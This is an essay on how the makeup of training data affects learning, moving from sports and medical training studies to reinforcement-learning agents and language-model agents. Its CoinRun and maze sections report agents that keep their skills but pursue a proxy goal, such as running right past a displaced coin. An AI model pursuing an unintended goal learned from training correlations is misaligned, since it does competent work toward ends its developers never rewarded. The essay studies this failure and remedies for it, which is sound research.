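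Krause first recorded how elite Australian juniors practiced their serves. Only 55% of serve practice included an opponent to return the ball, and less than 20% let the rally continue past the return. He and his colleagues then ran a training experiment with 33 junior players (*Enhancing skill transfer in tennis using representative learning design*, 2019). One group served with no opponent, a second served to an opponent but played no further shot, and a third served to an opponent and then played one more shot. Every player hit 56 serves twice a week for six weeks, and the researchers used ball tracking to analyze their serves in real matches before and after the training.

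On second serves in matches, the first two groups favored speed over placement, while the third group slowed down and favored placement. These changes did not lead players to win more points or hit more aces, even in the third group, whose practice was the most representative. Krause concluded that more representative practice is "not necessarily more effective" and that coaches should choose drills according to what a player needs to improve. With about 11 players in each group and no later test of whether the changes lasted, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

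It did provide good evidence for Brunswik's original point about measurement. The players also took a skills test, serving without an opponent, and those who had slowed their serves in matches served faster on this test. A coach who looked only at the test would have misjudged how the training had affected their match play.

Evidence from other sports is also sparse. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual-cognitive training in basketball*, reviewed programs that train young players' attention, anticipation and decisions, and found 11 separate groups of participants. Most of the evidence came from tests on the trained tasks or similar ones, and the few tests in real matches showed no consistent benefit. Champion, Middleton and MacMahon (2023), in *Many Pieces to the Puzzle*, add that there is little research on how representative practice has to be, and none on the extra physical and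 mental load that highly realistic practice puts on athletes.

### Practicing at the wrong distance

An older experiment seems to contradict the idea that practice should match the real task. In Kerr and Booth's *Specific and varied practice of motor skill* (1978), 64 children threw beanbags at a target. Among the eight-year-olds, one group practiced only from three feet, and the other only from two and four feet. The 12-year-olds followed the same plan one foot farther back. The children threw blindfolded, but between practice throws they could look at where the beanbag had landed. After 12 weeks, they all took a blindfolded test from the middle distance for their age.

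The first group had practiced at exactly the tested distance, while the second had never thrown from it. Yet the second group did significantly better at both ages, and the difference was larger among the younger children. Practicing on either side of the tested distance therefore worked better than practicing at it. Kerr and Booth limited this conclusion to varied practice that encompasses the tested distance.

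Other experiments had similar results. Gorman's *The Role of Variability in Learning Generalization* describes a 1995 experiment in which one group practiced 128 times with a tennis racket and another split its practice among tennis, short-tennis, squash and badminton rackets. The second group performed better with the tennis racket, despite having used it only 32 times. In experiments by Shea and Kohl, people learned to produce a particular amount of force. A day later, those who had also practiced similar forces made smaller errors on the target force than those who had practiced only the target. Extra practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because *Variability of Practice, Information Processing, and Decision Making* reports that Shea and Kohl gave another group an equal number of extra attempts at the target itself, which did not improve their learning.

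The effect has not held up consistently, though. In 2018, Willey and Liu ran a near replication of the beanbag study with adults. One group practiced from seven feet and the other from five and nine. The varied group was better at distances new to both groups, but no better at seven feet. The two results may not conflict, because the adults trained far more than the children had, with 20 sessions of 60 throws each. Varied practice may help beginners at the tested distance, but that advantage may disappear after more than a thousand throws.

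Other experiments found no benefit from varied practice. In *The effect of enhanced variability after performance stabilization through constant practice* (Ruano, Caballero and Moreno, 2022), 32 adults threw a virtual ball 440 times. Varied practice was no better than constant practice, even for people who switched to it after their performance had stabilized. In a golf study, *Don’t look, don’t think, just do it!*, two groups putted equally well to a central target after one had practiced with varied putts, although they had only 80 putts to learn from. Gorman notes that few researchers test a varied group on the exact task that the other group practiced, and that publication bias may be part of the reason. The original result therefore only weakly supports a general rule that practicing something else beats practicing the task.

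### The order of practice

The best recent summaries concern the narrower question of how the order of practice affects learning. Suppose everyone practices the same three kinds of throw. In blocked practice, people finish all the throws of one kind before starting the next, and in random practice they mix them. According to *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning*, the psychologist Battig reported in 1966 that random order made people perform worse during practice but better afterward.

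A 2024 meta-analysis, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*, combined 34 studies of how well people performed on new variations of a task after practicing. Those who had practiced in random order did better by 0.55 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.75 in laboratory studies, but only 0.34 and not statistically significant in applied settings, where coaches and teachers would want to use it. Both groups practiced the same tasks, so these studies can't show whether practice should include a wider range of situations.

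### Why variety might help

Researchers often use the word "variability" for different things. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed research on language, movement, vision and education, and concluded that varied input makes learning harder at first but leads to more general and robust performance. According to *The role of variability* (2022), an account from Raviv's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the review covered more than 150 studies and distinguished at least four kinds of variability, including the number of different examples and the schedule on which learners meet them. Nobody has compared the four kinds directly, so we don't know which helps most.

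The same account gives three possible reasons why variety helps. Varied examples may show learners which features matter. Color, for example, helps tell lemons from limes but not cars from trucks. Varied examples may also represent the world better because they include unusual cases. A child who has seen only Chihuahuas will struggle to learn what a dog is. Finally, varied practice may force learners to reconstruct what they know each time instead of repeating their last response, which strengthens memory.

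The second mechanism is close to Brunswik's argument, and here variety and representativeness go together, because real dogs vary. But it can't explain why varied practice would help on a test that used only one distance. Shea and Kohl's result fits the third mechanism better, because their learners improved on the very force they had practiced. The beanbag result also fits Richard Schmidt's 1975 theory, which inspired much of this research. Schmidt proposed that people have a general program for a type of movement, such as an underhand throw, and learn a rule for adjusting it to the situation. A child who throws from two distances learns more about how force relates to distance than a child who throws from one.

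People may not need to learn such a rule. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, found that varied practice improved later performance on a task of launching projectiles. They explained this by supposing that people remember individual attempts and generalize more broadly from them after varied practice. They also warned that many experiments ignore how similar the practice was to the test. Someone who has thrown from five and nine feet has practiced closer to a ten-foot test than someone who has thrown only from seven, and may do better for that reason alone.

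The choice between variety and repetition in training depends on whether learners will later face new cases or familiar ones. Gorman describes experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues in which people learned to classify birds, either from many examples seen a few times or from a few examples seen many times. Seeing many examples made people better at classifying new species, while repetition made them better at classifying the species they had studied.

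### The diversity hypothesis

The diversity hypothesis in decision research is the claim that varied experience prepares people for the unexpected. McDonald, Bugbee and colleagues, in *Diverse Experience Leads to Improved Adaptation*, describe a 2011 experiment by Brunstein and Gonzalez on luggage screening. Some people learned to spot a single category of dangerous object, such as guns, while others learned several, including guns and knives. When new kinds of object appeared, the people with varied training could classify them as potentially dangerous, but those trained on one category did poorly. McDonald and colleagues nevertheless consider the evidence for a general diversity hypothesis limited.

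McDonald and colleagues' own experiment supported the hypothesis, but it simulated a model of human learning instead of testing people. The simulated learners looked for a valuable goal in a grid, starting either from a fixed position or from a different position each time. Varied starts helped when the learners later had to begin somewhere new. McDonald and colleagues suggest that learners with varied starts were more likely to have already visited the places they now needed to cross. If people benefit for the same reason, diverse practice helps by covering situations that resemble the test, and may not help if it misses them.

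Comparisons of training methods can also mislead when people get different amounts of practice. In a 1968 experiment, Posner and Keele taught people to classify dot patterns that were distorted versions of a few originals. People who trained on heavily distorted patterns later did better on new heavily distorted ones than people who trained on mildly distorted ones. But everyone trained until they reached a set level of performance, so people with the more distorted patterns tended to get more practice. When Hu and Nosofsky gave everyone the same number of trials in 2024, the result reversed, and people trained on less varied patterns did better even on new, heavily distorted ones. Gorman points out that the original patterns also differed. Posner and Keele used recognizable shapes such as triangles and letters, while Hu and Nosofsky used random ones. Still, when practice time is limited,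 too much variety may prevent people from learning the basic pattern.

### Realistic simulators and useful cues

Medical educators have tested resemblance more directly, because realistic simulators are expensive. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviews 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators, some costing nearly six figures, with simpler ones. Trainees used them to practice listening to hearts and lungs, surgical techniques, or complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator improved performance compared with no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic ones, and average differences were 1% to 2%. Most earlier research had compared a simulator with no training at all, which can't show whether realism helps. Imperial College London's *The Wrong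 Question in Immersive Learning* notes that researchers had still not fully closed this gap 12 years later.

These results are evidence against paying for physical resemblance, but not necessarily against representative learning design. Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, recommended abandoning the word "fidelity" because it combines physical resemblance with functional task alignment. Physical resemblance is how much a simulator looks and feels like a patient. Functional task alignment is how well what trainees do on the simulator corresponds to what they will have to do in practice. For example, a recording of a heart murmur looks nothing like a patient, but it can preserve the sound that a doctor has to recognize.

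Sport scientists draw a similar distinction. A 2026 paper on handball, *Performing is adapting*, argues that a shooting drill against a stationary defender may look like handball but lacks the information players use in a match, such as movements that show a gap is about to open. The cricket machine has the same fault, since the batter uses a real bat against a real ball but can't see a bowler. Resemblance to the real task is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for practice to provide useful cues. The distinction also makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can explain any disappointing result by saying the practice left out the cues that mattered. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to identify those cues before training begins.

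Variety is separate from both. The children who threw from two and four feet had the same beanbag, target and blindfold as the others, and differed only in the distances they practiced. In the tennis experiment, the players who hit an extra shot had both more variety and more of a match's cues than those who served to nobody, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed their second serves. Krause and his colleagues rated their drills with a questionnaire, developed with coaches and researchers, that counts variety as part of representativeness, along with the flight of the ball and the need to make decisions. For switching between different shots, experts most often rated a drill of serves alone 1 or 2 out of 5, and gave a 4 to one in which the server played on after the return.

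## CoinRun: a game agent that learned the wrong goal from uniform levels

People in sport and medicine bring years of other experience to their training, so researchers can rarely trace a habit to a particular drill. An RL agent trained from scratch on a video game has only the experience the experimenter chooses for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used such agents to test what happens when the goal always coincides with something else during training.

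### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play from the pixels on the screen, using 100,000 levels generated by a program. The layouts varied so much that the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent could therefore earn full reward on every training level by learning either to reach the coin or to run to the right.

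The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, because a capable agent can do more damage than an incompetent one.

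The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. More accurate scoring could not have helped, because both rules deserved the same score on every training level. The agent trained on 100,000 different layouts, but they did not vary the coin's position, the one feature that would have distinguished the two rules.

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run right, so the researchers made the wall permeable to check. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Agents of this type also have a critic, a component that predicts how much reward will follow from each position. The critic's predictions hardly changed when a coin was visible, and in a typical run they peaked just before the wall. The agent's movements therefore fit running right as a proxy for getting the coin, while the critic's predictions fit reaching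 the wall.

Other games gave similar results. After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, an agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

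Knowing that two features are tied does not seem to be enough to predict which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that they usually followed shape instead, though some shapes and colors had much more influence than others.

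Brown and Young trained 96 of these agents on one goal and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as color, the agents also learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. These agents are tiny, but language models are also trained in several stages. If they behave similarly, developers can't judge a dataset's effect from its contents alone.

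### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. They compared these results with how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the right-hand end missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin had a little influence on its behavior.

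The range of positions that training has to cover evidently depends on the game. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, even where it had never seen one. In the cheese maze, however, Langosco and colleagues widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

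Some arithmetic shows why a small share might not be enough. Count 1 for a level on which the agent gets the coin and 0 for any other, and let $a$ be the share of training levels with a displaced coin. An agent that goes for the coin can average 1. An agent that runs right scores 1 on ordinary levels and, in the simplest case, 0 on the others:

$$(1-a)\times 1 + a \times 0 = 1-a$$

Learning the right goal therefore adds only $a$ to the average reward. At $a = 0.01$, that is 1% of the maximum, or a tenth of a point in CoinRun's scoring. If a sampler draws displaced-coin levels half the time, learning the right goal adds 50% of the maximum, or five points.

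The calculation assumes that the agent earns nothing by running right when the coin has moved. That is roughly what happens in *coinrun videos*, a set of recordings of the repeated experiment, where the agent runs to the end and the game eventually times out. If the agent sometimes hit the coin by accident, it would gain even less from learning the right goal.

A training procedure that found the exact best policy would learn the right goal for any $a$ above zero. Real training falls short of that, and an agent already earning 99% of the maximum may improve just as much by dying less often as by learning to pursue displaced coins. So an agent trained on a representative sample can fail to learn a distinction because it seldom matters. If displaced coins are just as rare in use, the average loss is also only 1%. The loss becomes serious if displaced coins later become common, or if one such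 failure does far more harm than the scoring accounts for.

### Selecting levels by regret

Oversampling would solve this problem if the developer knew which levels to oversample. In CoinRun that is obvious, but only after someone has noticed that the coin never moves. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find such levels automatically, and one of these uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

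$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and $V$ is the average score that a policy earns on that level. An agent that always runs right gets the best possible score of 1 when the coin is at the end, so its regret is 0. If the coin is elsewhere but reachable, the agent gets 0 and its regret is 1. If the coin is walled off, no policy can score, so regret is 0 again. A sampler that chose levels only for their low scores would fill the training set with impossible levels like this one.

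Unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses regret to choose training levels without a person picking them. A common version works as follows:

1. A program generates a batch of levels, and the agent plays them without learning from them.
2. The procedure estimates the agent's regret on each level and stores the levels with the highest regret.
3. The agent trains on the stored levels.
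4. The procedure updates its estimates. Regret falls on levels the agent has mastered, and new levels replace them.

An extended version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels if their regret is high. With either version, an agent that always runs right should soon encounter many levels with displaced coins, even though nobody specified that the coin's position matters.

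In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prevents goal misgeneralization. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly on it and still do badly on the right one. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$, as in the arithmetic above, so training may stop at that agent if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The proof shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policies the learning procedure tends to find.

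Their alternative is to minimize the agent's largest regret instead of maximizing its average score. An ideal policy that can see the whole level would have zero regret everywhere. A policy whose largest regret is at most $\varepsilon$ also has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, so its average score in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however common distinguishing levels are.

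This guarantee has demanding conditions. The procedure must be able to generate or find distinguishing levels, the reward must be correct on them, and the search for high regret must succeed. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee must also allow for regret that even the best policy couldn't avoid.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be when they drew training levels at random in fixed proportions.

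| Game | What usually went together in training | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The cheese and the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | The cheese and a dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | 10% |

The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Selecting levels by regret usually lowered the share needed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The strongest combination used ACCEL and calculated the best possible score on each level exactly. Agents trained this way learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

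Exact best scores are rarely available outside small mazes, so the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level is used instead. This estimate was misleading in Keys and Chests. An agent seldom does well by luck on a level with few chests, so its highest score stayed low and its regret looked small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. Regret-based selection is an automatic form of oversampling, and it still depends on coverage. It cannot help if there are no distinguishing levels and the random changes cannot create any.

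Selecting tasks by regret can also filter out impossible combinations. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues trained agents on pairs of instructions and mazes in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025). When they drew the two independently, most pairs were impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a maze without doors. Brunswik had objected to factorial experiments on similar grounds. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of a large sample of problems, while those trained on high-regret pairs did substantially better. One version began with single-room mazes and one-step instructions, and repeated small changes were enough to produce useful harder problems.

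### When generated levels drift from the target

Selecting levels by regret excludes impossible levels, but it can still include levels that are difficult and solvable yet unlike anything the agent will meet in use. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) argue that existing methods of environment design shift training away from the situations that matter, and that agents do worse as a result.

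They demonstrated this with mazes in which an agent sees only the tiles near it and isn't told where the goal is. In the target population, green "moss" tends to lie near the goal and orange "lava" away from it, so a good agent explores mossy areas first. Moss is the kind of uncertain but useful cue that Brunswik described. The same software can produce mazes where the relationship is missing or reversed, and an agent that trains on many of those has no reason to rely on moss.

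Garcin and colleagues measure the effect of drift by taking the agent's average score on levels in the proportions the procedure selects and subtracting its average score on the original training levels, weighted equally. A large difference means the agent does better on what the procedure selects than on the levels it was meant to master. Drift can occur even without generated levels. In Miner, a game from the same collection as CoinRun, they trained agents mostly on levels where the critic's predictions were poor. These agents scored lower on the full training set than agents trained on all the levels equally, and adding more levels did not fix the problem.

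Their remedy, data-regularised environment design (DRED), begins with a sample of levels from the target population, 512 in the maze experiment. They fit a generative model that converts each maze into a short list of numbers and back. They then make new mazes from lists that lie between those of two real mazes. They discard any maze that the agent never solves in its trial runs, and favor those where the critic's predictions are poor. The original mazes stay in the training set throughout, and the generated ones are added gradually.

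DRED earned about 1.2 times the reward of the next best method on 2,048 new mazes from the target population. It also solved about twice as many as the next best method on 448 unusual mazes that would almost never occur in the original sample, and about three times as many on mazes nine times larger. The methods that generated levels without reference to the target scored poorly even on the original 512 mazes. Garcin and colleagues also tested a version that replaced their generative model with ACCEL's random changes but kept the original mazes in the mix. It beat every method except full DRED, so keeping real examples in training may explain much of the benefit.

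Garcin and colleagues designed the maze population to expose this weakness, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. The result still provides evidence on whether a learner loses anything when its training breaks up natural correlations, which Brunswik's argument left open. An agent that can't see its goal needs cues to where the goal is, and it can learn those cues only if they are reliable in training.

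The moss mazes and CoinRun therefore seem to call for opposite remedies. In both, a visible feature of the level indicates where the reward is. Garcin and colleagues count it as success when an agent learns to follow moss, while Langosco and colleagues count it as failure when an agent learns to run right. The training data can't show which correlation to trust, because that depends on whether the correlation will hold in use. A generator fitted to the original CoinRun levels would presumably keep placing the coin at the right-hand end. A procedure that can rearrange the moss mazes could destroy the cue the agent needs. Someone has to specify the target population before levels are generated, which is the reference-class problem again.

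### Matched and mismatched distributions in theory

Even when a developer knows the target population exactly, copying its proportions may not be the best way to train. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers, training on a different distribution from the test distribution can improve test results, regardless of the function the model has to learn. González Palacios (2015), in *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution the "dual distribution."

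A simple case shows how this is possible. Take again a model whose use is 90% chat and 10% tool use, and suppose that learning one does nothing for the other. Suppose also that the error on each falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples of that kind. With $n$ examples, of which a share $p$ are chat, the average error in use is proportional to

$$\frac{0.9}{pn} + \frac{0.1}{(1-p)n}.$$

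With $p = 0.9$, matching the proportions gives an average error of $2/n$. Training on 75% chat gives $1.2/n + 0.4/n = 1.6/n$, which is a fifth lower. Chat already has so many examples that more of them help little, while each additional tool-use example still helps a lot. Under these assumptions, the best share for each kind of task is proportional to the square root of its share in use. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that mismatched proportions can help in many settings, even when nothing transfers between the parts. Moderately oversampling rare tasks can therefore reduce the ordinary average error, even if those tasks are given no extra importance.

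Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give a more exact condition for one family of methods. Kernel regression predicts an answer from the similarity between a new case and the training examples, and very wide neural networks can behave in much the same way. When the training answers contain no noise, the expected test error is

$$E_{\text{test}} = E_{\text{matched}} + v^\top O' v.$$

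$E_{\text{matched}}$ is the error the model would have on its own training distribution. The matrix $O'$ describes how the test distribution differs from the training distribution, and the vector $v$ depends on the task, the training distribution and the number of examples. A mismatch lowers the error when the last term is negative. But this comparison holds the training distribution fixed, so the error may fall simply because the new test cases are easier.

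The more useful experiment for choosing training data keeps the test distribution fixed. Canatar and colleagues took images of handwritten eights and nines and calculated how often to draw each image if the model could train on only 30 examples. The best distribution favored typical digits and gave lower error than drawing all the images equally. With more examples, the best distribution became flatter, and a distribution that was ideal for a small sample could be worse than others for a large sample.

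They found the same trade-off in a problem whose answer depended on 60 features, but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, it was better to vary only those 40 in training. With more, it was better to vary all 60, because a model trained without variation in the other 20 could not learn their effect. Hu and Nosofsky's dot-pattern experiment, where less varied training worked better for people with limited practice, fits this pattern. A narrow training set can thus be the right choice when data are scarce, but it leaves an error that more data of the same kind will never remove. Finding the best training distribution by this method also requires exact knowledge of the test distribution, so developers would still have to measure real use to decide how best to depart from it.

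Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that matching the training data to the test data is sometimes not optimal, even for the best learner that runs in a reasonable time. This rules out a poor choice of learning method as a general explanation for results like these. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. In his example, a secret key determines all the answers, and a handful of special inputs reveal the key one digit at a time. Random test cases almost never include a special input, so a learner that trains on such cases can't find the key in time. A learner that trains on the special inputs finds it quickly and can then answer everything.

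Pérez-Guijarro notes that the example depends on some cases being far more informative than others, and asks whether more natural examples exist. CoinRun's displaced coins are loosely similar, since an agent learns more about the goal from a few of them than from thousands of ordinary levels, but his theorem concerns a different kind of learning.

Other theoretical work shows when the advantage disappears. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyzes a form of linear regression in which the training data can give more or less weight than the target data to "high-frequency directions," roughly the fine detail of a problem. Shifted examples that give these directions more weight are worth more than the same number of target examples, but those that give them less weight improve how fast a model learns only if they far outnumber the target examples. In *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*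 (2025), a small model built like a language model learns from worked steps to decide whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a string is odd or even. Shifting the training distribution leaks information about those positions, which ought to help, but larger shifts always made the trained model worse.

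## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning on a few kinds of task

Researchers who train maze agents can generate as many levels as they like and know what each one contains. Developers who train language models with RL choose among far more kinds of task, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and SSI, suggested in November 2025 that benchmarks influence their choices. In the interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that developers hardly have to select pretraining data, because pretraining needs all the text they can get. For RL, he said, companies have teams that build new environments, and "people take inspiration from the evals" because they want a new model to score well at its release.

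Sutskever thought this could help explain why the models of the time did well on hard tests but failed at simple things. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second. He compared the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practices for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career.

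He offered this as a possible explanation, based partly on what he had heard about other companies. It holds only if developers choose tasks too narrowly and models generalize too poorly to make up for it. Patel pointed out that developers could either add more varied environments or look for a way of training that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in others. Representative sampling is a version of the first remedy.

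### Where benchmark tasks come from

If developers model their training tasks on benchmarks, any bias in how researchers chose the benchmark tasks carries over into training. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking whatever dataset was readily available. The share that used convenience sampling at all is either 27.0% or 39.3%, depending on which of two conflicting passages in the paper is right. The most common method, which 55.2% used at least partly, was to define a range of tasks and pick items within it strategically, much like Brunswik's canvassing.

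Bean and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so difficult reasoning always comes with easy arithmetic. A model's score on these questions can't show how it would handle the same reasoning with awkward numbers, and training on questions in the same style gives it no practice with such numbers.

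A few researchers have tried to define a population of tasks first. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. They also matched the tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do, to make sure the tasks covered most of the work.

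GDPval therefore has an explicit reference class, but its tasks are not a random sample from it. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, however many people work in it, and the experts chose which parts of their work to write up. The benchmark leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are also complete, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes an extension with 83 more tasks from 36 other occupations, which also doesn't weight occupations by their share of GDP. Weighting the scores by wages could correct the proportions among occupations, but it wouldn't add the missing kinds of work. Paid work is also a different population from the requests people bring to a model.

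### Training in one environment and testing in three others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used four text-based environments to study what happens to a model trained on a narrow set of tasks, which GDPval can't show because it is a test. In WebShop, an agent searches an online store for a product that meets a request. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck. ALFWorld simulates household chores, with commands such as "open fridge". SciWorld is similar but is set in a laboratory and requires longer procedures with specialized equipment. Cheng and colleagues (2025) and Huan and colleagues (2025) had already examined how training in one domain affects others, but Liu and colleagues note that little such work had covered tasks with many steps.

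They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The model almost never succeeded at WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little ability there to lose. They therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the first briefly with RL on WebShop. They trained the second with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the second model's success rates before and after 150 steps of RL in each environment.

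| Trained with RL on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Agents improved greatly in the environment they trained in and got worse in most of the others. With the first starting model, four of the six held-out scores fell, and the other two rose by no more than 1.5 points. This supports Sutskever's suspicion about narrow RL, at least for a small model. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, these agents became less skilled. When Liu and colleagues say that one environment "generalizes" better than another, they mean that training in it lowered scores in the other environments less.

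The agent trained on SciWorld kept 91% of the starting model's total score on the three held-out tasks, compared with 86% for Sokoban, 74% for WebShop and 71% for ALFWorld. Realism does not explain this order, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm than training on ALFWorld, which simulates housework. Similarity between tasks doesn't explain it either. SciWorld is the task most like ALFWorld, yet the ALFWorld agent did worse on SciWorld than the Sokoban and WebShop agents did.

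Liu and colleagues found that two other properties fit better: the richness of state information and planning complexity. They measured the first as the average number of characters in the description an agent receives at each step, and the second as the average number of steps the second starting model took, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. Sokoban was highest on both, with 3,114 characters and 44.0 steps, and SciWorld was fairly high on both. ALFWorld had by far the shortest descriptions, at 1,572 characters, and WebShop had the lowest average number of steps, at 33.9.

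### How much four environments can show

Neither property alone puts the four environments in the right order, and Liu and colleagues looked for properties to explain the results after seeing them. Four environments have only 24 possible orders, so a property unrelated to transfer would match the observed order by chance one time in 24. Anyone who considers enough properties, or combines two, will probably find a match. Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive."

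Planning complexity is also tied to difficulty. Because failures count as 50 steps, an environment where the starting model often fails will have a high average. Ranking the four environments by average steps gives the exact reverse of their ranking by starting success rate. Training on long plans may protect other skills, or a model may change less when it seldom earns a reward. Liu and colleagues partly addressed the second possibility by training on Sokoban for twice as long. The Sokoban agent's success rate then rose by 68 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's had, and the Sokoban agent still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld and WebShop agents on held-out tests.

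ALFWorld's last place also depends on the starting model. With the first model, ALFWorld and Sokoban tied for least harmful, and when Liu and colleagues combined the rankings from both models, ALFWorld tied with WebShop for last. Their results are good evidence that a realistic theme is not enough to protect a model's other skills. They don't test representative sampling, because none of the four environments is a sample of the situations in which people use such agents. ALFWorld, for example, only loosely resembles a real home.

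The evidence for richness is stronger because Liu and colleagues also varied it experimentally. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the descriptions, such as a remark that the wall was blue. They tried this in three of the environments with each starting model, and the combined held-out score rose by between 6% and 33% in all six cases. But 14 of the 15 individual scores remained below the starting model's. They suggest, for example, adding a monitor showing a WebShop page to an ALFWorld room. Where the added text came from a test environment, some of the improvement could come from coverage of that environment rather than from richness.

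A representative sample of household tasks would not include this extra text. But the text may help, as moving the coins did in CoinRun, by making it harder for an agent to succeed through habits that work only in the original environment.

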